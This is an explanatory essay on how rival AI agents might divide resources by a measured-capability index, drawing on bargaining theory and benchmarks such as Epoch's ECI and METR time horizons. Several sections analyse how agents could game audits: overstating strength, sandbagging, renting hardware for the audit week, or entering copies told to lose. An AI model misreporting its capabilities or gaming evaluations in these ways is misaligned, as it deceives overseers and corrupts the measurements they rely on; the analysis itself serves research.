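# Measuring and verifying AI capability to set shares of power among rival agents

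## Why rival agents would tie shares to strength, and why they would misreport it

AI agents with different goals can want the same things, such as computing hardware, electricity, money or the authority to decide some question. They can fight over these things or divide them by agreement. One kind of agreement gives each party (each *member*) a share that rises and falls with its strength. The members agree on a number to represent strength, the *index*, and measure it again as they grow. To keep the arithmetic simple, the total they divide, their *joint gains*, can be set at 100 points per period.

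Nobody has reported a deal of this kind between AI agents. Most of the theory comes from the study of war between states, which has long dealt with the same problem. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes power-sharing deals between states, companies or individuals as something that might one day be possible, but only if the means of enforcing them first become much more powerful.

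### Why share, and why a fixed split fails

Fighting uses up resources, which is enough to make sharing attractive even to agents with no goal in common. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), a political science paper, illustrates this with two parties who can split $100 by agreement or fight for all of it. A fight costs each party $20, and each has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20). Both therefore prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30, from 31–69 to 69–31 in whole dollars. These splits form the *bargaining range*, and its width limits how much error an index can have before one party would rather fight. The argument assumes that the prize can be divided, that neither party is risk-seeking, and that each side has some true probability of winning, even if neither knows it.

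If one party's chance of winning rises to 80 percent, a fight is worth $60 to it and nothing to the other. The even split that both accepted last year now gives the stronger party $10 less than it could expect from fighting, so it will demand new terms and can credibly threaten to fight for them. Any fixed split can fail this way if the parties' strengths change enough. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a 2025 post about states racing to build advanced AI, gives the usual remedy, which is to divide the stakes roughly in proportion to each side's strength. An index makes that remedy a standing rule, so that shares change as strength changes and no party has to start a fight to show that it has grown stronger.

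### Two reasons why rational parties still fight

If a better deal than fighting always exists, wars between rational parties need explaining. Fearon finds two explanations that hold up: private information, which the parties have reason to misreport, and the inability to commit to a deal. (He also considers prizes that nobody can divide, and finds this less convincing, because parties can usually add side payments or take turns.)

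Private information can lead to fights by making rivals disagree about who is stronger. If two parties each feel sure of winning, each will value the fight at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them that much. But agents with the same information ought to reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, at least one must know something the other does not. Both would gain by pooling what they know, but each also wants good terms and so has a reason to overstate its strength. If a rival demands less from parties that say they are strong, every party will say so, and the rival will learn nothing from the claim.

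Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence on Russian forces and knew how much a decade of reform had improved its own army. It had repeatedly offered compromises, but it could not use what it knew about the two armies in negotiations. The Russians had no reason to believe an unsupported claim of strength, and to make the claim believable Japan would have had to explain how it planned to win, which would have made winning less likely. A trusted measurement of strength is meant to solve this problem, but an agent will also refuse to show its war plan to an auditor.

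The commitment problem can cause a war even when everyone agrees about strength. Suppose 100 points are at stake in every period, a point next period is worth 0.9 points now, and the winner of a war takes all the points from then on. One party is in decline. It would have a 70 percent chance of winning a war today, but only a 40 percent chance from the next period on. It loses 300 points by fighting, whoever wins. All the points, present and future, are worth 1,000 today, so attacking now is worth 700 less 300, or 400. If the declining party waits, the rising party will push its share down to the least it would accept later instead of fighting, which is 10 points a period. Even if the rising party hands over all 100 points today, waiting is worth only 190 to the declining party. It therefore attacks to avoid the terms it would face later. In Fearon's general form, with the stakes in each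 period set at 1, the declining party attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising party's chances of winning now and later, δ is the weight on next period's gains, and c is the declining party's loss from fighting.

An index can help here, within limits. If a rule binds both parties to proportional shares, the declining party gets 70 points now and 40 in each later period, worth 430 in all, and it prefers peace. If its cost of war is only 200 points, though, attacking is worth 500 and the same rule fails. Attacking can be worth more because victory makes the party's current advantage permanent, whereas its share under the index shrinks as it weakens. The rule also has to bind the rising party after it has grown strong, which measurement alone cannot ensure.

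### Merging under agreed weights

In *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, Dai (2008) compared cooperation between two AIs with cooperation between two companies. Companies that trade bear the costs of haggling, of enforcing contracts and of the deals they miss because each knows things the other does not. If they merge instead, they bear *agency costs*, the losses that arise when managers' goals differ from the owners'. Dai thought AIs could avoid most of both kinds of cost by building a third AI to maximize a weighted average of their utility functions (numerical statements of what each agent wants), then transferring all their information and assets to it. Each would have to verify the new AI only once, while building it, which Dai thought much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. Repeated mergers might eventually combine a whole society of AIs into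 one.

A merger of this sort would remove the commitment problem, because no separate party would remain to grow strong and reopen the terms. It would also make the weights final, so any mistake in them would last as long as the merged AI did, whereas parties using an index can correct a mistake in the next period. Dai did not say how the parties would arrive at the weights.

Some AIs might also be unable to merge. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai still expected AIs to coordinate with less effort and on a larger scale than people can, but pointed out that an AI built to let humans shut it down or change it could seemingly not merge with an AI that lacked this property. Such agents would have to stay separate and find another way to divide power.

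Commenters on *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a post on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, disputed the weights. The optimists argued that war wastes resources and happens only because the parties disagree about its likely outcome. They expected sufficiently rational AIs to agree on that outcome and trade in the same proportion, or to merge and bargain over the weights. An AI that could destroy half of what the other valued would get a heavier weight without ever having to do so. If the two could not agree on the odds, they could commit beforehand to accept the result of a simulated war, or of a real one fought in one percent of the universe. On this view, hidden strength need not distort the weights either. An AI that claimed a secret advantage could ask for more, and the other could promise it on condition that an agreed check then confirmed the advantage.

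One sceptic of the check, with Fearon's paper in mind, suspected that a lack of information serious enough to make agents fight might also stop them from agreeing to exchange information. Mentioning a secret advantage gives some of it away. The advantage might even be a way to cheat on commitments, in which case a check that relies on commitments would do little good. The AI that makes the promise may have to reveal its source code to be believed, which would expose its own secrets. Taken to its conclusion, this argument requires both sides to reveal everything to a neutral arbiter that controls all the resources, so they would have to merge before they could bargain about the merger. Others worried that if the ability to do damage earns a larger share, agents will invest in that ability or fake it. The optimists replied that agents would already take the predicted losses from an arms race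 into account when they bargained, but conceded that bargaining between AIs was "a very hard problem and we know almost nothing about it".

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) modelled agents that can commit to disclosing private information on conditions, and proved that certain conditions are sufficient for efficient outcomes without an outside mediator. An earlier version, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), explored cases where conditional disclosure brings full cooperation and unconditional disclosure does not. The optimists were therefore right that a conditional promise to disclose can work in principle. However, *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that such devices require agents to reveal their commitment strategies or source code, which may be impractical.

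DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) assumes that agents have no private information in Fearon's sense, though DiGiovanni expects that real AIs will have some. In the model, two AI agents first decide which commitments to make and how much to learn about each other's. Each then follows a program that fixes its demands and what it will do if the demands clash. DiGiovanni leaves out private information on the grounds that it probably would not qualitatively change what the model implies for the most promising ways to reduce AI conflict, such as the *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off than the old way would have. That simplification may be fair for comparing such measures, but anyone designing an index has to include private information, because members who already knew each other's strength would not need an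 audit.

### What a false report is worth

Suppose three members, A, B and C, have true strengths of 50, 30 and 20 and divide 100 points in proportion to their readings on the index. Each member's share is its reading divided by the sum of all three readings.

| What happens | Readings (A, B, C) | Shares (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| All three report truly | 50, 30, 20 | 50.0, 30.0, 20.0 |
| B overstates by 10 | 50, 40, 20 | 45.5, 36.4, 18.2 |
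| B really grows by 10 | 50, 40, 20 | 45.5, 36.4, 18.2 |
| A and C overstate by 10, B is honest | 60, 30, 30 | 50.0, 25.0, 25.0 |
| A hides 10 | 40, 30, 20 | 44.4, 33.3, 22.2 |

If B overstates its strength by ten units, it gains 6.4 points from A and C. Smaller members gain more from the same lie, which would bring C 7.3 points and A only 4.5. Honesty is a greater disadvantage when others cheat, since B drops to 25 points if it reports truthfully while A and C both overstate. The rule therefore encourages *inflation*, which means showing more strength than one has. Fearon adds motives that would exist without any index. A party that looks strong may deter later challenges, and one that faces many rivals may want a reputation for losing little when it fights.

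The readings and shares are the same whether B has really grown or has faked its strength, so an auditor who sees only the number 40 cannot tell which happened. The difference matters because a member that has really grown can back its claim in a fight. If the others refuse it a larger share, they recreate the problem with the fixed split, but if they grant one for growth that never happened, they give up points that B's actual strength did not oblige them to give.

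Hiding strength, by contrast, lowers a member's share. A loses 5.6 points in every period in which it conceals ten units. Tying shares to strength therefore discourages *sandbagging*, which is deliberately performing below one's capability when measured. A member will sandbag only to gain something outside the division of shares.

### Why a member might hide strength anyway

Surprise is one such gain. Fearon noticed that states conceal their capabilities for this reason but wrote that nobody had yet worked out the theory. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2009) models it. A player who is privately either weak or strong demands a share, and a rival accepts or rejects the demand. If the rival rejects it, the two go to war, but the rival first decides whether to buy extra arms. Slantchev assumes that arming is worth its cost only against a strong opponent. The player therefore wants to look strong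 while bargaining and weak if bargaining fails, but the rival judges its strength from the same demand in both cases.

Suppose each side would lose 10 points in a war, and arming would use up another 20 of the rival's points. Arming cuts a strong player's chance of winning from 80 to 50 percent, and a weak player's from 40 to 30. Before subtracting the 20 points for arming, the rival saves 30 points by arming against a strong player and 10 by arming against a weak one, so it arms only if it thinks the player is more likely to be strong than weak. In equilibrium, a strong player can demand 80 points and run a one-in-four risk of war against an armed rival, or ask for 70, as a weak player would, and be certain to get it. Both choices yield 70 points on average, and a strong player sometimes makes one and sometimes the other. If the rival initially sees a 60 percent chance that the player is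 strong, a strong player feigns weakness two-thirds of the time.

In other cases, a strong player makes the modest demand only because the rival may reject it and go to war unprepared. This happens when the player would gain less from having the demand accepted than from fighting even a prepared rival. Slantchev's historical case is Korea in late 1950. China secretly moved more than 300,000 troops into the country, while the American command estimated their number at about 70,000. General MacArthur's offensive, launched on 24 November, ran into them and collapsed. Secrecy let China surprise the Americans, but it also gave up any chance that a visible army would have made them stop.

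In the model, feints become rarer when surprise is more valuable to the strong player, because the rival sees the danger and arms as a precaution. They become more common when arming takes more of the rival's resources. Under an index, a member therefore has most reason to hide strength from others who would need many resources to prepare against it. The member must also think the deal is reasonably likely to break down, because hiding strength gives it a smaller share in every peaceful period and benefits it only if the deal fails.

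A more ordinary motive for hiding strength is to get lighter duties. The members may charge stronger agents more for common costs or inspect them more closely, probably using the same index. A would then gain by hiding ten units if the reduction in its duties were worth more to it than the 5.6 points of share it gives up. The deal's drafters can remove this motive by keeping the burden of the duties on each unit of strength below the value of the share that unit earns.

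The remaining motive for misreporting is fear of a preventive attack, which follows from the commitment problem. If rivals can see how fast a member is rising, they may strike while they still can. Fearon points out that a rising party can have reason to give away some of its new strength, or limit it, to avoid being attacked. Hiding that strength could also prevent an attack, and the member would keep all of it. It would forgo the larger share its growth had earned, but it might consider that a small loss until it was strong enough to stop worrying about an attack.

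## How accurate the measurement has to be

The bargaining range limits how wrong an index can be, and the range's width depends on what the members would lose by fighting. Suppose two members are dividing 100 points. The first has a p percent chance of winning a conflict, and fighting would lose the first member c₁ points and the second c₂, whoever wins. Fighting is then worth p − c₁ points to the first member, which accepts any share above that. It is worth 100 − p − c₂ to the second, which accepts any split that gives the first less than p + c₂. The range runs from p − c₁ to p + c₂, so its width is c₁ + c₂.

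Suppose the index gives the first member a share equal to its estimated chance of winning, and that the first member would lose c₁ points by fighting and the second c₂. The first member will prefer to fight if the estimate is more than c₁ points too low, and the second will prefer to fight if it is more than c₂ points too high. If c₁ is 5 and c₂ is 15, the estimate can be up to 5 points too low or 15 points too high before either member prefers to fight. The members can move the share 5 points in favour of the first, which has less to lose, so that the estimate can be off by up to 10 points in either direction.

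The index therefore has to be precise when members would lose little in a conflict. Suppose two equally strong members divide 100 points in proportion to their readings. If each would lose 20 points in a conflict, an auditor could double one member's reading by mistake and the other would still prefer the deal to a fight. If each would lose only 2 points, a reading about 8 percent too high for one member would make the other indifferent between the deal and a fight.

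As Fearon notes, the losses from a fight have to be judged relative to the stakes. If a fight would destroy the same amount of hardware whatever the members were fighting over, a prize ten times as large cuts the loss in points to a tenth, and the index has to be that much more accurate. Caution lowers the accuracy needed. Members who dislike gambling will accept less than their average winnings from a fight, and Fearon shows that this alone creates a bargaining range, even if fighting destroys nothing.

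### When members know only their own strength

So far both members have known p, and only the index could be wrong. In practice each will know more about itself than about its rival. *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2010) models one side making a take-it-or-leave-it offer to a rival that may be strong or weak. Either type of rival would accept a generous offer, but a strong one would go to war over a smaller offer that a weak one would accept. The side making the offer chooses the smaller one if it thinks the probability that the rival is strong is below g/(g + c₁ + c₂), where g is the gap between a strong and a weak rival's chances of winning.

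If the rival would win 75 percent of the time when strong and 50 percent when weak, and the two costs add up to 10 points, the side making the offer will risk war unless it thinks the rival is at least 71 percent likely to be strong (25/35). If an audit narrows the gap between the rival's two chances of winning to 5 points, that cut-off falls to 33 percent, so risking war makes sense much less often.

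A better procedure than an ultimatum might avoid the gamble. Theorists had studied many procedures one at a time, and small changes in the rules, such as who may make an offer and when, often overturned their conclusions. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), Fey and Ramsay looked for "game-free" results, which hold for every procedure that ends in either a settlement or a war. The procedure can include any number of offers, private messages or an arbitrator. An index built from members' own reports is such a procedure, so the results apply to it.

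Fey and Ramsay cannot check every procedure separately, so they rely on the *revelation principle*, a theorem from economics. Any procedure can be replaced by one in which each member tells a clerk how strong it is, and the clerk does whatever a member of that strength would have done in the original negotiation. Lying to the clerk gets a member the same result as imitating a member of another strength in the original negotiation. Rational members would already have done that if it paid, so they gain nothing by lying. Whatever they can achieve through any procedure, they can therefore also achieve through one in which they honestly report their strength. If no procedure based on honest reports can guarantee peace, then no procedure can.

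Fey and Ramsay illustrate this with a small crisis. One country challenges another, which either gives in or resists. If it resists, the challenger either backs down or fights. Each country's cost of war is either high or low, and only that country knows which. In one equilibrium, the challenger always makes its challenge, a defender with high costs gives in, and a challenger that meets resistance fights only if its own costs are low. The clerks can reproduce these outcomes with a table of four entries, one for each pair of reported costs. If the defender reports high costs, it gives in. If it reports low costs, the challenger fights when it reports low costs too and backs down when it reports high ones. A negotiation with dozens of offers would still reduce to four entries, as long as each side had only two possible costs.

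Fey and Ramsay add the condition that agreements are *voluntary*. Either side can reject a settlement after seeing its terms, and will use whatever the negotiation has revealed about the other side to decide.

### Why private costs are harmless and private strength is not

Suppose first that everyone knows p, but only each member knows how much a conflict would harm it. An arbitrator can then keep the peace by proposing p points for one member and 100 − p for the other. Each receives what it would have won on average by fighting, without the harm, so both accept however large that harm would be. Neither has to disclose its expected harm, and lying about it would gain nothing.

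Some procedures, such as an ultimatum, can still lead to war when costs are private. Fey and Ramsay also prove that if costs can be as low as zero, any procedure that always keeps the peace must, like the arbitrator, give each member an expected share that does not depend on its private cost. A member with low costs can then do better than one with high costs only if the procedure carries some risk of war. For an index, the auditor therefore has to get p right but needs only a rough lower limit on the members' costs, to know how precise the measurement should be.

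Private strength causes more trouble, because what a member can win by fighting depends on how strong its rival is. Suppose two members each have a strength of 1 or 3, with equal chances, and each member's chance of winning a conflict is proportional to its strength. Both know these odds, but neither knows the other's strength. A strong member wins half the time against another strong one and three-quarters of the time against a weak one, or 62.5 percent on average. If 100 points are at stake and each side loses 10 by fighting, a strong member expects 52.5 points from a conflict and will not settle for less.

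If a deal never ended in conflict, claiming to be strong would carry no risk, so every weak member would do it if it brought a larger share. Strong and weak members would therefore have to expect the same share. Strong members insist on 52.5 points, so weak members would have to get 52.5 as well. Two members would then need 105 points, but there are only 100, so no deal can always avoid conflict.

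In general, let W₁ and W₂ be the average chances of winning, in percent, for the strongest version of each member. They add up to more than 100 because each member, at its strongest, might face a weaker version of its rival. If the costs of conflict, c₁ + c₂, are less than W₁ + W₂ − 100, no procedure with voluntary agreements can guarantee peace. In the example, the threshold is 25 points, a quarter of the prize. Fey and Ramsay let strength vary continuously, but their argument depends only on the strongest version of each member, so it also holds when strength has two levels.

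They also show that peace is possible once the costs of conflict reach the threshold. A simple procedure achieves it by giving each member a fixed share, whatever anyone claims. In the example, if a conflict costs each member 12.5 points, even a strong member expects only 50 points from fighting, so both accept an even split.

An index built on unverified claims can therefore keep the peace only if each member's expected share is the same whatever it claims about itself. Its actual share may still vary with the claims, but the result is something like a fixed split. If shares are to follow strength, the index has to be based on something other than the members' own claims.

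Evidence that others can check would be enough, but members may not want to supply it. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of the field, notes that weapons inspectors could verify whether a country has nuclear arms, yet a country that refuses inspection may deter its enemies without alarming anyone else. A rebel group that reveals who finances it gives the government a chance to cut off the money.

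### How much a measurement helps

A measurement only has to rule out enough of a member's possible strengths, not find the exact one. Suppose an audit establishes that each member in the example has a strength of either 2.5 or 3, with equal chances. A member at 3 then wins 54.5 percent of the time against one at 2.5, and 52.3 percent on average across the opponent's two possible strengths. The threshold drops from 25 points to about 4.5. If the two possible strengths are a and b, with b the larger, the threshold is 50(b − a)/(b + a) points. This formula gives how precise an audit must be at each cost of conflict.

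| Total cost of conflict, in points | Lower possible strength must be at least this share of the higher |
|---|---|
| 25 | 33% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 5 | 82% |
| 2 | 92% |
| 1 | 96% |

The audit has to narrow estimates of the members' chances of winning, and a complete list of their assets may not do that. Baliga and Sjöström recount that before the First World War, British leaders expected to win because of their country's wealth, while German leaders expected to win because of their military technology and strategy. Each side could have known the other's wealth and weapons perfectly and still disagreed about which would decide the war. A close balance of strength is not dangerous in itself, because two members who agree that they are almost equal can split the points almost equally. But members may end up fighting if they agree that one is stronger and disagree about by how much.

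When the total cost of conflict, C, is below the threshold, T, peace is no longer certain, but it may still be likely. Baliga and Sjöström calculate the smallest possible chance of war in a model where each side's strength is equally likely to fall anywhere within a range, and its chance of winning rises steadily with its strength. That minimum is (1 − C/T)/2. With a threshold of 25 points, the chance of war is at least 10 percent if the total cost is 20 points and at least 30 percent if it is 10. An audit that cut the threshold to 10 points would make guaranteed peace possible in both cases.

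An audit may also leave a small chance that a member is much stronger than it looks, which makes a guarantee harder to get. If the probability of a strength of 3 in the example is 10 percent instead of 50, the threshold rises to 45 points, because a strong member can be fairly confident that its rival is weak. But strong members are also rarer, which can lower the risk of war. Baliga and Sjöström give a formula for cases where only one side's strength is private. Suppose that side wins 75 percent of the time if strong and 50 percent if weak, and the total loss from conflict is 10 points. The chance of war is at least 17 percent if the side is equally likely to be strong or weak, but the minimum is only about 6 percent if it has a 10 percent chance of being strong. Members who accept a small risk of conflict need a less precise index than members who want none.

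The procedure also affects how precise the measurement must be. Fey and Ramsay consider a case where one side knows p and the other knows only that it lies within an interval, with every value equally likely. A fixed settlement can keep the peace if the two sides' combined losses from conflict would be at least half the width of the interval. If the uninformed side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer instead, the combined losses must be at least the full width, because otherwise that side would rather demand more and risk conflict. If an index leaves p uncertain by 5 points either way, peace requires combined losses of at least 5 points under the fixed settlement and at least 10 under the take-it-or-leave-it offer.

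### Whether the result depends on its assumptions

Baliga and Sjöström report that binding contracts do not solve the problem, even if the two sides can sign any treaty and enforce it perfectly. A strong member that expects to do better by fighting will refuse to sign. For a contract to work, the members would have to commit before they knew their own strength, when neither expects more from a fight than an even chance of winning, minus the losses from fighting. Agents that can bind themselves to disclose information if certain conditions are met, as in DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, are another exception, because they can prove their claims.

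The result would also change if a war could start only when both sides chose it. Fey and Ramsay made that assumption in an earlier paper and concluded that two sides could not go to war merely because both were optimistic. Slantchev and Tarar object that the assumption allows one side to impose a peace that the other finds worse than fighting. Their objection seems right for an agreement between rivals, unless the members can physically stop each other from attacking.

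More rounds of bargaining do not help much. Fey and Ramsay's main results still hold if the two sides can fight for a while, break off and negotiate again. Fey and Kenkel (2019), in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, find that when only one side has private information, for each of a wide range of complicated procedures, some take-it-or-leave-it offer would produce the same risk of war and the same division. Repeated offers make no difference when delay is harmful, because a side that is going to fight eventually will fight at once, and if nobody is going to fight later, there is no reason to put off a settlement. Fey and Kenkel also looked at real crises and found no significant link between ultimatums and war, as their theory predicts.

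Both papers assume, however, that nothing the two sides do while bargaining changes what a war would be worth. This excludes surprise attacks, which are one of the main reasons a member might hide its strength. Neither paper covers members that keep growing while the deal stays the same, in which case error also builds up between measurements.

A subsidy from a third party can make a deal possible. In the example with costs of 10 points each, the deal failed because the members needed 105 points and had 100. A third party could close the gap by adding 5 points on condition that both stayed peaceful. In general, Fey and Ramsay find that the subsidy must be at least W₁ + W₂ − 100 − (c₁ + c₂). They suggest that a powerful country or an international organization might pay it, but warn that when the costs of conflict are low, the subsidy can approach the value of the whole prize.

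An audit can replace most of the subsidy. If each member would lose 1 point in a conflict, the sponsor would have to pay 23 points when strengths could be 1 or 3, but only about 2.5 points after an audit had narrowed the possible strengths to 2.5 or 3. The sponsor would therefore save by paying for the audit if it cost less than about 20 points.

### What a mediator can add

A mediator with no money, power or information of its own cannot guarantee peace below the threshold, because Fey and Ramsay's result covers procedures with mediators. Such a mediator may still make war less likely. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) studies two sides that are each either strong or weak, where only the side itself knows which. A mediator hears from both in confidence and then either recommends a split or gives up, in which case they fight.

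Their model can use the same odds as the example, with each side equally likely to be strong or weak and a strong side beating a weak one three times out of four. In their model, war destroys a fraction of the prize, so the likelier winner loses more from it. This lowers the threshold from 25 percent of the prize to 20 percent. Their formulas give the chances of war below. The figures for direct talks assume that both sides tell the truth in a single exchange of messages.

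| Share of the prize that war destroys | Chance of war with the best mediator | Chance of war with direct talks |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 11% | 19% |
| 15% | 23% | 24% |
| 10% | 55% | 55% |

The mediator helps most when the damage from war would be just below the threshold. It doesn't help at all when war would do little damage, which is when the members would most need help. Better measurement doesn't have this limit, because it lowers the threshold.

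The mediator's advantage over direct talks comes from keeping secrets. Suppose war destroys 18 percent of the prize. If both sides say they are weak, the mediator recommends an even split. If only one says it is strong, the mediator recommends giving that side 61.5 percent of the prize about 56 percent of the time, and an even split otherwise. If both say they are strong, the mediator recommends an even split about 57 percent of the time and otherwise gives up. A strong side that is offered an even split therefore knows only that its rival has about a 44 percent chance of being weak. At those odds, fighting is worth exactly half the prize to it, so it has no reason to refuse. In direct talks, it would find out if its rival was weak and then demand more.

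Truth-telling depends on the mediator's willingness to give up. A weak side that claims to be strong may get a larger share, but if its rival makes the same claim, the mediator may give up. In the best scheme, the weak side expects about 46.8 percent of the prize whether it lies or not. Hörner and colleagues conclude that mediators who cannot commit to giving up may do no better than direct talks. Even an arbitrator who could impose the terms on sides that had agreed to take part would prevent no more wars than this mediator does.

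Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested the scheme on human subjects. Pairs of players, each knowing only their own strength, had to divide a resource. They either exchanged messages directly or communicated through a computer that ran the best mediation programme, whose rules everyone knew. Players were more honest with the computer, and especially more willing to admit that they were weak, but they reached peaceful settlements no more often than players who talked directly.

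Casella and colleagues trace part of the failure to the even offers. Under the scheme, a strong player can expect the same payoff from accepting an even offer as from fighting. If even a few weak players claim to be strong, a strong player who gets an even offer is more likely to be facing a weak opponent, and fighting becomes the better choice. Strong players in the experiment refused less often than this reasoning implies, but often enough to cancel the benefit of mediation. Players also lost very little by making these mistakes, so they had little reason to correct them.

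AI agents might calculate better than the players did, but that would not necessarily make the scheme safer. An agent that expected even a little lying and calculated its best response exactly would always refuse the even offer.

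## Choosing what to measure

A precise audit is useful only if it measures something that would decide a conflict. The members therefore have to choose a quantity before they argue about measurement error, and they can judge each possible quantity by asking four questions. Does it track bargaining power, meaning what a member could secure for itself if the deal broke down? Can the other members observe it? Can a member change it without becoming stronger? Does it stay the same when a member copies itself or splits in two, which software can do far more easily than a state or a company?

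### Four candidates

| Measure | Tracks bargaining power | Others can observe it | Moves without a real change | Same after copying or splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Partly, since it leaves out software | Fairly well | Yes, with hired hardware | Yes |
| Test scores | For the skills tested | Yes, if the tester can run the agent | Yes, with training aimed at the tests or revised tests | No, if each copy counts |
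| Contests | Well, if they resemble the real conflict | Yes, but they expose tactics | Yes, with thrown games or new opponents | No, if each copy counts |
| Economic output | Loosely | Through accounts | Yes, with prices | Only as value added |

Computing power is the easiest measure to add up. Two data centres with 50,000 chips each count the same as one with 100,000, however many agents run on them. Large data centres are also hard to hide. But a chip counts the same whether the software on it is good or bad. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses test scores to estimate how fast algorithms improve, and a hardware index would miss all of that improvement. A member could also hire extra chips for the week of the audit.

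Economic output reflects both hardware and software, but it rises when prices rise, and it leaves out abilities that a member does not sell, such as breaking into a rival's computers. Production capacity, which oil producers use for their quotas, moves less with prices. A member can also raise its total sales by splitting into two firms. If it sells 100 points' worth of finished work, and after the split the first firm sells half-finished work to the second for 60, their combined sales are 160. Their combined *value added*, which is sales minus purchases, stays at 100.

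Contests come closest to measuring the chance of winning directly. Under the Elo system from chess, a player rated d points above its opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of the time. The members could use that figure as a share if the contest resembled the conflict they wanted to avoid. But a more realistic contest reveals more about how a member would fight, and the same problem kept Japan from proving its strength in 1904. Ratings also depend on which other players take part. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, re-anchored the Elo scale for two of its tests to make ratings more stable as new models joined. A member can also raise its rating by entering copies of itself and telling them to lose to the original.

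### Putting many tests on one scale

A single test stops being useful once every strong agent scores near 100 percent, so an index that has to last needs many tests of different difficulty. *Item response theory* is a set of statistical methods for combining them, which researchers in education developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The research group Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a test is

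1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is the test's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope sets how sharply scores rise around that point. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning skill, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty on this scale, 145.4. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI, which has a steep one.

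Epoch's program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the scores, so Epoch does not decide in advance which tests are hard. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that models count as more capable if they do well on difficult tests, and tests count as more difficult if capable models do badly on them. The overlap between results lets Epoch compare two models that never took the same test.

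The program produces a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch publishes their average and an interval that should contain the true value with 90 percent probability. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so those two models have no error bars, and every other model's interval shows its position relative to them. In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores. Leading models can be close together on such scales. On a different composite index, which Artificial Analysis revised in September, GPT-6 Astra scored only 4 points above OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

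The two fixed points make ECI unsuitable for proportional shares as it stands, because it measures how far apart two models are, not whether one is twice as strong as the other. Members at 150 and 160 would get 48.4 and 51.6 points. If Epoch had put its two reference models at 30 and 50, the same members would score 50 and 60 and get 45.5 and 54.5 points, with no change in their capability.

It may also fail to measure a member that is far ahead. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 percent, so a member with close to full marks on almost every test could not be measured until someone wrote harder ones.

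A high score on tests does not guarantee equally good work outside them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of ECI, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the measured speed-up in progress was mostly in programming and mathematics, which AI companies had targeted and where a computer can check the answers. A member that trains on checkable work really does improve, but an index made largely of such tests will overstate its general improvement, even if there is no cheating.

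### Measuring in hours of human work

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that is easier to interpret. Its *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. The agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results:

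ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b·log₂(t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, and a and b are the numbers that fit that agent best. The chance is 50 percent where the right-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Two agents with the same horizon can therefore be good at quite different tasks.

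METR published new results in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a single evaluation, so an auditor who measures members one after another could end up with readings two weeks apart. If two equal members are both growing at that rate, the later reading will be about 9 percent higher, which is enough to break a deal in which each member would lose only 2 points by fighting.

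Estimates of time horizons can have very wide error bars. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post from early 2026, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the test suite had few very long tasks and the model had already solved most of the suite. Suppose shares are proportional to horizons and a rival's horizon is known to be exactly 12 hours. Opus 4.6 would get 50 of 100 points on the central estimate, 31 at the bottom of the interval and 85 at the top. In May METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it had then. Its November suite includes longer ones.

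Some of the error comes from the human times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would be serious for a forecast but much less so for a division of shares, because the proportions between members' horizons are still right if every horizon is 2.3 times too long.

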